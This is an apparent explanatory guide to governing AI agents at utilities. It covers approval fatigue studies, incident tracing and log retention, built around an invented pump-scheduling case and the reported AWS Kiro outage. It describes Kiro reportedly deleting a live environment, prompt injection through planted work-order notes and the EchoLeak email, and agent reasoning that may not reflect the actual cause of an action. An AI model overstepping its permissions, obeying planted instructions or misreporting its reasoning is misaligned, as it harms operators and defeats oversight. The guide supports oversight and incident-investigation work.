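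Step 4 is the hardest to reconcile with the two documents. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's control of equipment without a person involved, but don't forbid it. ASD's ACSC wants a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, and releasing a standby pump arguably isn't one. But the standby matters a great deal if another pump fails during those four hours. A cautious company would stop at step 3. It would lose little time, because approval takes a few minutes and the job takes a crew hours. Step 4 makes more sense for tasks where waiting for approval would cause problems.

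### When approval becomes routine

At step 3 the company depends on a person reading each request properly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who approve a stream of requests stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. They also worry that, in the longer term, the more an agent does, the less its overseers practise the skills they need to judge its work.

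Anthropic, which sells AI agents, ran the largest recent experiment on whether people refuse dangerous commands when an agent asks for approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test, in which 1,053 paid participants used the company's coding agent and it asked them to approve its commands. At one point, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 participants (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

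People and software did little to make up for each other's mistakes. The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the participants caught only six of them. An operator that adds a tired approver to an automated check may therefore gain much less protection than it expects.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval requests with the automated check. The participants also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. A planner at a water company knows the pumps, would have to deal with the consequences of a mistake, and might see only five requests a week, while a programmer may see hundreds a day. The planner would probably do better than 13.6%, but nobody has measured by how much. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

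The same company also reports that, in ordinary use, people approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They may have rejected many plans over taste rather than danger, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. The water company therefore has its agent submit one schedule of all the week's pump releases instead of a separate request for each step.

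Fewer requests won't help if the errors are hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, but they often missed faults that passed the available checks, and were often highly confident when they did. Some checked the code, but with generic tests that could not have revealed the fault. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one person described checking a system's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to do a good job. The same could happen at step 3, where the company hopes to see a year without trouble.

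At a pumping station, a silent fault might be a schedule that looks fine but takes pump 1 out of service while the standby pump is waiting for a part. Software can flag this conflict by comparing each schedule with the list of open repairs. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such automated checks for anything that doesn't need judgement. These checks catch only the conflicts that someone thought of in advance, so the planner still has to look for the rest.

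A better display may not help much with that. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a report on three user studies, participants missed small but important errors in a detailed list of an agent's steps. The researchers then built an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A company that judged the new display by its planners' confidence would wrongly conclude it had solved the problem.

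The table relies on planted errors because a high approval rate can mean either that the agent is very good or that the planners have stopped reading. The company also uses its record of approvals to decide whether the agent should advance, so an inattentive planner would both let a bad request through and leave a clean record that supports giving the agent more freedom.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether planners spend less and less time on each review, rotating them between tasks, and ensuring that whoever approves an action does not benefit from it. At the water company, maintenance planners have targets for completed repairs, so a control-room operator approves the pump releases. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring planners in this way is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data in performance reviews. Planners may also become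 good at spotting planted errors, which tend to look alike, without getting better at spotting real ones.

Their position paper does not include a trial of these measures at a utility. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the wider evidence as thin, because most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. The water company should expect its planners' attention to fade, but it will have to measure how quickly.

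### What changes after the launch

Permissions tend to accumulate because each new one removes an annoyance. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users of Anthropic's coding agent had written standing rules that let certain commands run without approval. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Anthropic reports that the share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. These are programmers managing their own computers, and a utility's IT department would keep tighter control. But the planners who copy drafts by hand have the same reason to ask for an exception.

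The water company sets every permission beyond reading to expire after three months unless the agent's named owner gives a reason to renew it. Credentials for releasing a pump last for a single request. These limits will sometimes interrupt useful work, and renewals could become routine approvals. But the default is safe, because a permission that everyone forgets about expires.

CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They suggest training staff to check an AI's output by other means, including separate vibration sensors and their own senses. An agent that works well may still become unavailable. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes attacks that use up an organisation's quota of tokens, the small units of text by which suppliers meter AI use. The agencies that issued the October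 2026 guidance advise infrastructure operators to keep manual fallbacks ready.

At the water company, planners write every fourth schedule without the agent. They lose about a quarter of the time the agent might have saved, but they stay in practice and give the company schedules to compare with the agent's. The worry about skills may be overstated, and people may adapt as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while it works. Their reply is more persuasive about the difficulty of oversight than about how quickly an experienced planner would lose the ability to plan, for which they have mostly early evidence from other kinds of work.

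The developer may also change the agent after the company has tested it. For example, Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that, from 14 August, new sessions on several of its plans would use the automated check by default. Users who had fixed a different setting kept it, and large business customers had more time. On Anthropic's own figures, the change made the product safer. But if an operator on one of those plans had named human approval as a safeguard and had never fixed the setting, it could have lost that safeguard within a week without deciding to.

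A contract can prevent some of this. CISA and its partners advise operators to negotiate control over when AI features turn on or off, and to require vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping earlier versions so that an operator can return to one that worked. The water company's contract fixes the model version and requires notice of any change. When the model changes, the agent returns to step 2 and repeats a saved set of tests.

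Under this rule, if the model changes every six months, the agent can never complete the twelve months at step 3 and so can never reach step 4. The company could keep the old model for longer, but it would also keep that model's weaknesses, and the developer may eventually withdraw the model. Or the company could accept some of the evidence from the previous model, assuming that the new one behaves similarly. Neither document says how much evidence should carry over.

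### Choosing the numbers

CISA and its partners tell operators to set thresholds for switching from AI back to conventional systems, but suggest no values. In their worked example, a fictional AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead should cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, improve the equipment's overall effectiveness by 10%, and keep data collection within 80% of the network's capacity. They give no number for acceptable errors, requiring only that false alarms be "rare". The May guidance contains no numerical thresholds for expanding an agent's independence or withdrawing it.

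A single national limit on error rates would be too strict for some operators and too lax for others, because a rate that is tolerable at a station with a standby pump could be unacceptable at one without. But if the guidance gives no figures, two similar water companies could look at the same record and reach opposite decisions, and neither would know which was being careless. A manager under pressure to show savings could also choose a threshold after seeing the results.

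The company can reduce these problems by setting its thresholds in writing before each step begins and basing them on its own past performance. Before the agent drafts anything, the company would review a year or two of schedules that people wrote and count the serious errors. Few organisations keep such a count, and the result may be uncomfortable, but it would give the company a better starting point than a round number.

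Even a sensible threshold can be a weak test when the numbers are small. At step 2, planners have to catch at least 11 of 12 planted errors. If they catch only three errors in four on average, which is too few for the company to rely on, they would still pass by luck about one time in six, assuming each catch is independent of the others. The company could make the test stricter by planting more errors, but each one takes some of the planners' attention away from the real items.

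## Detecting and reconstructing what an agent did

Suppose the water company's agent has reached step 3, where it acts only with a person's approval. One Tuesday at 8:00, the station's controller releases pump 2 so that a crew can replace its seals. An hour later, a request arrives to release pump 3. The controller rejects it because its rule requires the other two pumps to be available. Customers notice nothing, but the agent has scheduled two of the three pumps out of service for the same morning, and a person has approved it. Without the controller, the station would have had only one pump left to meet peak demand, which requires two.

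The refusal automatically returns the agent to step 2, and staff look for the cause. They find that the agent had read a contractor's note about servicing the two pumps together. If the agent misread an honest note, the company needs clearer notes and a check for overlapping repairs. If somebody wrote the note to manipulate the agent, the company must also find out who did it, search for similar notes and distrust whatever the agent has stored since reading it.

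### What ordinary monitoring misses

Conventional security tools monitor networks, computers and accounts. They would not have raised an alarm here, because the agent logged in with its own account and used a tool it had permission to use. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop also said that conventional monitoring may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's account of the workshop summary, NIST Internal Report 8621. They named "reasoning-layer telemetry" as one of their priorities. It records what happens between an agent's input and its action, including the model's written reasoning.

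Many of these events may involve no attacker. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research company Gartner, forecasts that internal causes such as oversharing and misguided AI behaviour will account for at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*.

Extra telemetry helps only if somebody looks at it. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* advises companies to feed agent records into the security tools their staff already use, because nobody watches a second console. It also warns that narrow alarm rules miss new kinds of failure, while broad ones produce too many false alarms. At the water company, a narrow rule that raised an alarm when a schedule took two pumps out of service at once would have been enough, and it would not have needed access to the model's reasoning.

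Even logs that the agent can't alter may contain its own account of what it did. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar recommends treating an agent's account as a claim and checking it against the logs of the systems it acted on. The pump controller's log is good evidence of which release the agent requested and when, but it doesn't record why.

### The trace of one bad schedule

Here is a shortened, invented trace of the pump case. The contractor had meant the crew to do one pump after the other during a single crane hire.

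| Entry | Time | Event | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 5 Oct, 06:00:02 | Start | The weekly planning job starts the agent under its own identity; model version and settings |
| 2 | 06:00:04 | Memory read | "Crews like to share a crane between jobs", stored on 9 March |
| 3 | 06:00:09 | Tool call | Search for open work orders on pumps 1 to 3; two results |
| 4 | 06:00:10 | Data read | Work order 5127, note from the contractor's account: "P2 and P3 need new seals. Do them together, one crane." |
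| 5 | 06:00:31 | Reasoning | "Both seal jobs should happen together to share the crane. Book both for Tuesday." |
| 6 | 06:00:38 | Tool call | Schedule submitted: pump 2 out Tuesday 08:00–16:00, pump 3 out Tuesday 09:00–15:00 |
| 7 | 06:00:39 | Memory write | "Service pumps 2 and 3 together"; source: work order 5127 |
| 8 | 09:14:20 | Approval | The control-room operator approves the week's schedule 11 seconds after opening it |
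| 9 | Tue 6 Oct, 08:00:00 | Controller | Pump 2 released |
| 10 | 09:00:00 | Controller | Pump 3 refused: pump 2 unavailable |

Entries 4 and 5 are the most useful for telling a misreading from a planted instruction. In this version, the note gives the crew advice about a crane, and the agent takes "together" to mean "at the same time". In a planted version, the note might contain a sentence telling the scheduling software to release both pumps whatever the usual limit, and the agent's reasoning might treat that sentence as an order. Entries 6, 9 and 10 would be the same in both versions, so investigators could not tell the two versions apart from a log of actions alone.

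Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that an agent's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. A model could follow a sentence planted in the note and still write about the crane in its reasoning. Investigators should therefore treat the reasoning as weaker evidence than it looks, and start by comparing the agent's copy of the note with the one in the maintenance system. They also need the note's edit history and the name of whoever was using the contractor's account.

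Even a sentence addressed to the agent doesn't prove malice, because a contractor who has learned that software reads the notes might write one to be helpful. The US agencies' definition of a control incident doesn't handle this case well. According to National Law Review, an action counts as "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed it, so an action directed by a well-meaning contractor may count as uninstructed even though someone asked for it.

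In entry 7, the agent stored its mistake as a general lesson. That lesson could spoil next week's schedule even if someone deletes the note, so staff have to clear the memory as well.

The entries also come from several systems, each with its own clock. If the maintenance system's clock runs ten seconds slow, an edit made just after the agent read the note would appear to have been made before the agent read it. Investigators might then blame the agent for text it never saw. The company has to synchronise its clocks, or at least measure the differences, before it needs the trace.

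### What to record before a failure

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to set out what a report on a security incident involving an AI agent should contain. It calls for a record of the whole sequence of events. An incident involving a simpler AI system may come down to one input and one output, but an agent combines tools, data and other agents as it runs, sometimes in ways that never occurred in testing. The combination can cause an incident even if every part works as intended.

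Their list has 17 items, several of them in pairs, with one item for what the design allowed and another for what happened. For tools, the report should list those available to the agent, with their versions, and each call the agent made, with the values it sent and the response it received. An investigator can then tell whether the agent chose the wrong tool, the tool was faulty, or a manipulated agent misused a sound tool. If an update on Friday had caused the work-order search to also return closed orders, the agent might have read a note that was years out of date. Without the tool's version number, staff would probably blame the model.

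Pustozerova and colleagues also want a record of everything the agent read or changed, including its memory. If the agent can rewrite its memory, the log must include the contents in full, because the original may no longer exist. The log must also record where each item came from. The March entry about sharing cranes looks harmless, but an attacker could plant several such entries over months that mislead the agent only in combination.

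Delegation needs its own record because agents can act for people or for other agents. The log should show who started the job, each handover, and whose identity and permissions the agent used for each call. If the water company's agent had used a planner's account, entry 6 would name the planner. The log should also show how the agent's results were used afterwards, as SC Media recommends. For example, the company's purchasing software might already have used the approved schedule to hire a crane for Tuesday.

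The report should give both the level of autonomy the design allowed and the level the agent actually had. By design, a person at the water company decides every release. An approval after 11 seconds suggests that the agent more or less decided this one by itself. Reading time is a crude measure, though, since the operator might have discussed the schedule with a colleague beforehand. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open how best to document autonomy.

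Ezell and colleagues designed their framework mainly to explain how agents cause harm, with or without an attacker. They sort the causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from the agent's design, including its training and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose an action or carry it out. The framework does not assume that an agent thinks as a person does. At the pumping station, the agent made a cognitive error when it noticed the note but misunderstood it. The note's ambiguous wording was a contextual factor, and the lack of any check for overlaps was a system factor.

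The two lists overlap on prompts, reasoning, actions and tools. Pustozerova and colleagues add memory access, delegation and messages between agents, because attackers can exploit all three. Ezell and colleagues ask for more about the model, including its exact version, the log of recent changes, and settings such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much its output varies. Pustozerova and colleagues' table has no row for those, although earlier reporting schemes for AI systems may cover some of them. At 9:00 on Tuesday the water company doesn't know whether anyone attacked it, so it has to keep the evidence on both lists.

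Without a full trace, investigators may be unable to tell why an agent failed, as happened with EchoLeak. This flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, let a malicious email with hidden instructions extract private data. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the software around the model had not filtered out the instructions, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for the user's request or recognised it as foreign and complied anyway. The difference matters because labelling outside text more clearly might solve the first problem but do little for the second.

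Full traces take up storage and may contain employees' names or details of a plant's weaknesses. MeriTalk reports that workshop participants saw a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the full trace available to investigators.

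The operator may not have the complete record, because developers, cloud companies and resellers can each hold part of the evidence. Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to provide that evidence. If the water company's vendor refused to help, staff might have only the records in their own systems, such as the note, the submitted schedule and the controller's log. They would know what went wrong but could only guess how the agent got from the note to the schedule.

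### Replaying the failure

Engineers often diagnose ordinary software by reproducing the fault. The workshop participants noted that this is harder with agents because their outputs vary. In NIST's workshop programme, *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that forensic work on agents fails without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. For the pump case, the envelope would contain the model version and settings, the agent's instructions, its memory, and the work orders as they stood at 6:00 on Monday.

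Even then, replaying the task gives a failure rate rather than a yes or no. Suppose the agent double-books the pumps in one run out of 20, and the runs are independent. Twenty replays would all look fine about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), so 20 clean replays would not rule out the note as the cause. The company would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

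The company could then change one thing at a time. If the double-booking disappears when staff reword the note to "one after the other", the wording probably contributed. At such a low failure rate, the comparison would take a few hundred runs, but each lasts under a minute and can use the spare controller. Replays can't establish what the contractor intended. They may become impossible if the developer withdraws the model version, so the company should run them soon after the event.

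### Stopping an agent that holds several credentials

Disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent, so participants in the NIST workshop discussed containing agents based on what they have authority to do rather than where they run. The water company therefore lists every credential its agent holds: one for sensor readings, one for work orders, one for the drafts folder, and any unused permission to release a pump. Staff revoke all of them, including the read-only ones, because a planted note could still affect an agent that can read it.

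Saul warns in his workshop slides that killing an agent can corrupt the state of systems that depend on it. At 9:00 on Tuesday, pump 2 is disassembled for repair, and the stopped agent was due to request its return to service at 16:00. If nobody takes over that request, the pump may stay out of use overnight even though the repair is complete.

Stopping an agent can also destroy evidence. The text the model was working with may exist only while the session runs, and Pustozerova and colleagues note that manipulated material in it may not survive the incident. A sensible order is to revoke the agent's permissions, save the session, stop the agent and then hand its unfinished work to people. If the agent could still hurt someone in the meantime, staff should stop it first, even if that destroys evidence.

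The automatic return to step 2 has already removed the release permission, which matters because agent failures can unfold faster than people react. Staff still have to save the session and hand over the work. Lambros adds that recovery from an agent incident has to produce both repaired software and evidence for the organisation's governance. Whoever restarts the pump agent should be able to show what changed and why the change is enough.

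### How long to keep the logs

The EU's AI Act requires certain high-risk AI systems to log events throughout their lifetime, and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. The high-risk category includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Lawyers could argue over whether an agent that schedules repairs is a safety component. The EU agreed in 2026 to delay the requirements, which now apply to these high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the law prescribes no specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, so a company might comply with a log that lacks the detail needed to explain a failure.

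They also warn that six months may be too short for an attack that builds up gradually. In the trace, the agent used a memory it had stored on 9 March, 210 days before it wrote the bad schedule. If the company had deleted its logs after six months, the record of where that memory came from would have disappeared in early September. The memory would have remained, but no one could have checked who put it there.

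Delays in discovery also use up part of the log retention period. According to TechRadar, one AI developer took 72 days to detect a false tip that its model had sent to the police, another notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and a third took about four months to confirm a breach. All of these delays are shorter than six months, but after a four-month delay, an investigator with six months of logs can look back only two months before the event, and the oldest entries continue to expire during the investigation.

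Saul advises companies to check that they keep logs for at least their average time to detect an incident. Some incidents take much longer than average to detect, so the water company would do better to keep logs for its longest plausible detection time plus the period of history an investigator would want. It might keep full traces for 18 months, and keep memory writes, permission changes and approvals, which take up little space, for as long as it uses the agent. It should also suspend all deletion as soon as an incident begins.

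A developer's copy may be deleted much sooner. Ezell and colleagues reported that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A utility has good reasons to want such an agreement, but it must then keep the records itself.

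### What caused the AWS interruption?

In December 2025 an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption had lasted 13 hours and had begun after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system. Reuters wrote that, according to the newspaper, Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, and Amazon never published its internal report on the cause.

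Amazon confirmed the interruption but attributed it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Its public statement says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. The statement calls the interruption brief but gives no duration, and it does not address the reported deletion. Amazon says it has since added numerous safeguards but names only one, mandatory peer review for access to live (production) systems.

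The two sides also disagree about a second outage. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, but The Decoder reports that Amazon had said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if something went wrong in an internal system.

The two explanations of the December event are compatible. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, which explains why Kiro could delete the environment but not why it chose to. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, excessive access is a contextual factor and a bad choice of action is a cognitive error, and one incident can involve both.

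Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Gizmodo agrees that a person could have made the mistake, but replies that no person did. Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Testing that claim would require comparing how often engineers and agents with the same permissions delete something they shouldn't, and neither side has offered that comparison.

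Investigators could use Kiro's trace to answer narrower questions. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports an AWS spokesperson's statement that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. If that setting was on, the trace should show who approved the deletion and what Kiro had told them. If it was off, a log of configuration changes should show who switched it off. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a second-hand press summary, adds that Kiro's changes normally needed approval from two people, but that the agent had its operator's permissions. If this is right, investigators should ask why those permissions let the agent avoid the second approval.

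Amazon sells AI agents to its cloud customers, as GeekWire notes, so it has a commercial reason to prefer "user error" as the explanation. The unnamed sources may have had motives too, since Gizmodo reports that Amazon's engineers would rather have used competitors' coding tools. Outsiders have no primary evidence to help them choose between the two accounts. At the NIST workshop, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University criticised AI incident records more generally for relying on second-hand reports of failures.

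### Looking beyond the last mistake

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), a method for investigating accidents. It treats an accident as a failure of control across a whole organisation, rather than a chain that ends with one person or part to blame. Managers, staff, software and machines all enforce limits on one another, and they need feedback to do it well. An investigator asks why those controls were not enough and why each action made sense at the time. The table applies the method's main steps to both cases.

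| Step | AWS interruption | Pump schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Define the loss and the limit that should have prevented it | Should one engineer's permissions be enough to delete a live environment? | Two pumps must always be available |
| Map the controls and the feedback | Who granted the role, who reviewed it, and did anyone get a warning before the deletion? | Did the operator's screen show the overlap, or two separate rows? |
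| Ask why each action made sense | What did the engineer believe the role allowed? What task and information did Kiro have? | Why did 11 seconds seem enough? Did the agent have the two-pump limit in front of it? |
| Look for pressures across the organisation | Did pressure to use Kiro affect how carefully teams set it up? | Did months of good schedules lead managers to postpone an overlap check? |
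| Improve the controls | Does the new peer review cover an agent's permissions as well as an engineer's? | Who would notice if the new check stopped working? |

The question about pressure comes from Gizmodo's report that Amazon had pushed its staff to use Kiro. Nothing published shows that this contributed to the interruption. CAST includes such questions because a company that fixes one badly configured role but leaves the pressure in place may soon have another. A CAST investigation would treat "misconfigured access controls" as an early finding, and then explain how the configuration came about and why nobody caught it. Amazon may have done this internally. It says its Correction of Error process reviews incidents regardless of their effect on customers.

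CAST needs some adaptation for agents. Investigators using it normally try to find out what a person believed about the state of the system, and they can interview that person. An agent questioned afterwards generates new text, which may have little to do with what happened. The nearest substitute is the exact material the model had when it acted, so a CAST investigation also depends on the trace. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage, and a utility that tried CAST on an agent would probably have to work out much of this adaptation itself.

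The method is also slow because it requires interviews with people in several departments, and a small water company may not want to spend weeks investigating an incident in which no customer lost water. Two teams could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and a long list of contributing causes makes it easy for managers to fix only the cheapest. In the pump case, the cheapest fix is a good one, because software that rejects overlapping repairs would have blocked the schedule whether the agent misread the note or followed a planted instruction. But the software would not stop a planted note that asked for something else, so the company still has to find out who wrote this note and why.

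## What one operator can learn from few failures

The water company had one event to learn from, the double-booked pumps, and no customer lost water. A failure that cuts off a town's supply should be much rarer. The company therefore has to judge how dangerous its agents are mostly from years without a serious failure, and those years provide less information than they seem to.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

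Suppose serious failures happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, then gives the chance of seeing none:

P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

The chance of seeing no failures is e^(−λT), where λ is the average number of failures per agent-year (one agent working for one year), T is the number of agent-years observed, and e is about 2.718. Suppose, for illustration, that there is one serious failure per 200 agent-years, so λ is 0.005. An operator with 10 agents would wait 20 years on average for a failure, and its chance of having none in the first year would be e^(−0.05), or 95%. If the agents failed ten times as often, that chance would still be 61%, so one year without a failure does little to tell the two cases apart.

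By the "rule of three", the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after no failures in n trials is about 3/n. At that rate, a clean record would have only a 5% chance, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. After one clean year with 10 agents, the bound is 0.3 failures per agent-year, which is 60 times the true rate in this illustration. Lowering the bound to the true rate would take 600 agent-years without a failure. This operator would need 60 years to accumulate them, and it should expect three failures in that time.

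The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. If a company's agents can only read old work orders, those narrow permissions, rather than the year without failures, give it good reason to believe that its true rate is far below 0.3.

The rule works for tasks as well as years. To finish step 3, the water company's agent must make 100 requests without the pump controller refusing any. That record is still consistent with a refusal rate of up to 3%. Such a rate may be acceptable while the controller checks every request, but the record would be poor evidence for letting an agent take an action that nothing else checks.

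An early failure, by contrast, leads an operator to overestimate the risk. One failure in the first 10 agent-years suggests a rate of 0.1 per agent-year, 20 times the true rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one failure in 400 agent-years to more than one in two. Among 300 identical operators, about 15 would see a failure in the first year. Those 15 might well ban their agents while the other 285 gave theirs more freedom, even though all the agents were equally dangerous.

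### What pooling adds

The same 300 operators would learn much more by combining their records.

| In one year, at one serious failure per 200 agent-years | One operator | 300 operators, every failure reported | 300 operators, one failure in ten reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-years | 10 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Expected number of known failures | 0.05 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Chance of knowing of none | 95% | About 3 in 10 million | 22% |

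With 15 failures in the pool, investigators could estimate the rate at between roughly one failure per 360 agent-years and one per 120. They could also compare the 15 agent traces. If ambiguous notes contributed to six of the failures, for example, the water company would know that its own case was not isolated.

Poor reporting removes most of this benefit. With an average of 1.5 known failures a year, more than one year in five would have none, and anyone who took the reports as complete would put the rate at one in 2,000 agent-years. A count of failures also gives no rate unless operators report how many agents they run. The average rate may not fit any single operator, because the same agent can pose very different risks at a station with a standby pump and at one without. Operators already have channels for exchanging security information, but reports sent through them would have to include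 the number of agents and what each is allowed to do.

### When the model changes, or everyone shares one

The calculation assumed a constant failure rate, but a model update can change the rate. If the developer replaces the model every six months, an operator with 10 agents gathers only 5 agent-years of experience on each version, and a record with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.6 on the rate. The operator could also count experience with earlier versions, giving each version half the weight of the one after it. The total would then be 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, which never exceeds 10 agent-years, so even decades without a failure would not bring the bound below 0.3.

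In six months, 300 operators who pool their reports gather 1,500 agent-years of experience with a version and can expect to see seven or eight failures. Frequent updates therefore make pooling more valuable, if the reports arrive before the next version.

Operators that use the same AI model cannot assume that their failures are independent. *SoK*, a review by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) of how advanced AI changes risk in critical infrastructure, warns that a compromise in the AI supply chain can create a common risk for otherwise unconnected organisations. This supply chain includes model weights, cloud providers and update channels. The review describes how this can happen but does not measure how often it does.

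A shared cause of failure can change the statistics a lot. Suppose the average of 15 failures a year comes entirely from bad updates, which arrive once every two years on average and each cause a failure at 30 operators at once. The chance that all 300 operators have a clean year is then 61%, compared with about 3 in 10 million if the failures were independent. A clean year across the whole sector would be weak evidence of safety, because the number of updates matters more than the number of agents. The harm would also be different, since 30 utilities would need the same vendor's help on the same morning.

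One advantage of running the same model is that companies with similar tools can learn more from each other's failures.

Counting failures also does not tell an operator how many kinds of failure it has yet to see. The Good-Turing method roughly estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. If six of the pool's 15 failures were the only ones of their kind, the estimate is 6/15, or 40%. But Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no method can guarantee a small relative error in this estimate without further assumptions about how the probabilities are distributed. A company that has seen no new kind of failure for years can conclude that new kinds are uncommon, but whether it puts the chance at one in a thousand or one in a million depends on its assumptions.

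### Correcting the action or questioning the rule

If an operator has too few failures to learn much from counting them, it has to learn more from each one. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, drew a useful distinction in the 1970s between single-loop and double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, people correct an action so that it meets the existing rule. In double-loop learning, they also ask whether the rule is right. A thermostat set to 20 degrees does the equivalent of single-loop learning when it turns on the heating at 19, while someone who asks why the office needs to be at 20 degrees is doing double-loop learning.

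At the water company, staff could reword the contractor's note and remind the control-room operator to read more carefully. Those steps would correct people's actions, but the company could also question its rule that one person approves a whole week of pump releases on one screen. It introduced the rule to spare staff a stream of small requests. The pump case suggests that the rule has a drawback, but one case isn't enough to tell whether the drawback outweighs the benefit, and a company that rewrote its rules after every event would never keep one long enough to find out. Argyris and Schön worked mainly from case studies and consulting, so their distinction between correcting actions and questioning rules is better used to prompt questions than to predict results.

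*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reports an example from an executive whose airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, a maintenance crew left the covers off both engines' drives, and the engines lost their oil in flight. The causes looked unrelated until the airline noticed that the pilot and the crew had both been hurrying, because the company treated on-time departure as a key goal. The airline might not have noticed this pressure from either accident alone.

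*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses two ways organisations can learn when they have almost no cases to study. One is to experience an event more richly by collecting several people's observations and interpretations of it. The water company could ask the contractor, the crew leader, the control-room operator and the vendor for separate accounts before anyone settles on a cause. The other is to simulate events that nearly happened or could have. The company could work through what would have happened if the controller had received a wrong reading for pump 2, or if the third pump had failed at 9:30.

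March and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in both approaches. An organisation needs its people to agree on what happened so that they can act together, but it also needs their account to be correct. Everyone could accept a vivid story about a careless contractor even if it were wrong. Their paper is a theoretical essay, and they do not promise that these methods produce valid knowledge or better performance.

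### Do organisations learn from failure?

Larger studies have tried to measure whether failures make organisations safer. In *Failing to learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied orbital rocket launches worldwide from 1957 to 2004. They compared each launch's outcome with the launching organisation's number of earlier successes and failures. They found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and knowledge gained from failure faded more slowly.

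Haunschild and Sullivan studied 310 US airlines that had 1,346 accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1997. Two people read the official investigation reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error or maintenance. Airlines whose recent accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have lower accident rates. An increase of one standard deviation in variety across an airline's events went with 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, against an average of about 4. Repeated failures of the same type did not reduce later failures of that type, except where the accidents had a single cause.

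Experience was also spread unevenly among the airlines. The 12 largest had about 44 accidents and incidents each over the 15 years, or roughly three a year. The 174 medium-sized regional airlines had about two each over the entire period. In 929 of the 2,710 yearly records, the airline had had no accidents or incidents in the previous three years, so the researchers could not calculate a variety score. An operator with 10 agents would usually be in the same position.

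Bennett and Snyder (2017) later cast doubt on this kind of evidence in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*. They generated 1,000 random attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure and no learning built in. The standard method, which predicts the next outcome from the running totals of past successes and failures, still showed statistically significant "learning from failure". When they repeated this on 1,000 random data sets, such false results appeared far more often than the 5% that the usual test allows.

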